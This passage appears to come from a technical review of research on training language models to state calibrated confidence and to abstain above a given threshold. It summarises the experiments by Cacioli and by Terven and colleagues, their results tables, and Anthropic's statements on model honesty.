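The choice of training examples can decide whether a model learns anything about its confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence for each question rose from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. This target measures the model's accuracy, although Cacioli calls it self-consistency. Ten identical wrong answers would get the lowest target.

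The preregistered plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. Almost all the confidence targets for these questions were high. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed by the preregistered criteria.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which the plan had not included. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practicing the format.

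The rescued model marked almost every answer either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the first group and 22.3% of the second, which implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Its ratings are therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, but the percentages are not accurate. The model's accuracy on the questions fell again, this time to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy had fallen just as far when the training set contained only right answers.

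Training with shuffled targets also damaged the format of the replies. On 498 MMLU exam questions, Cacioli's program could parse only 66 of that model's replies, compared with 470 after training with the real targets and all 498 before training. Accuracy on MMLU apparently rose from 54.2% before training to 77.4% after training with the real targets, but the model replied in a different format after training, and Cacioli scored the two sets of replies with different programs. Both this increase and the rescue, which was shown in a single training run, need replication.

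### Training a model to abstain at a requested threshold

Training can also target the decision whether to answer. In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B factual questions with a stated confidence threshold t (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and abstaining 0. As under Kalai and colleagues' rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

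They trained four versions by reinforcement learning with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested them at 65% and 85%. One version saw the same changing thresholds in its prompts, but its reward always used 75%. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 labeled answers to decide which of its answers to release. The table gives averages for the two test thresholds:

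| Method | Score, TriviaQA | Share answered | Errors among answers | Score, NQOpen | Share answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained, reward uses stated threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained, reward always uses 75% | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
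| Recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Separate selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious but barely taught it to use the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points in the version whose reward used the stated threshold and by 2.2 points in the version whose reward ignored it. Which version scored higher varied across three training runs, so the study does not show that matching the reward to the threshold helps. Moon also had only partial success in training a smaller model to apply a threshold.

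Terven and colleagues point to an obstacle that arises because their algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers and only one is right, the right answer's advantage is (1 − t) − (−t) = 1, whatever the threshold t is. The model can learn from the size of the penalty only when some replies answer and others abstain. A model that rarely abstains therefore has little chance to learn when to abstain, much as it cannot learn to use confidence values that it never writes.

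The selector did best on both sets, but its score on NQOpen, which it had not trained on, was still below 0, the score for always abstaining. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. An annotator reviewed 150 replies and judged 40 answers right that the program had marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the selector's NQOpen score to −0.004 and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

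### Anthropic's statements about its models

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that honesty includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. PCWorld's *Claude Opus 4.8 is learning to say AI’s three hardest words* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 is more honest about what it does not know. These statements are weak evidence that the models' stated percentages are accurate, because a model can say "I don't know" more often and still be right on far fewer than 90% of the answers it reports 90% confidence in.
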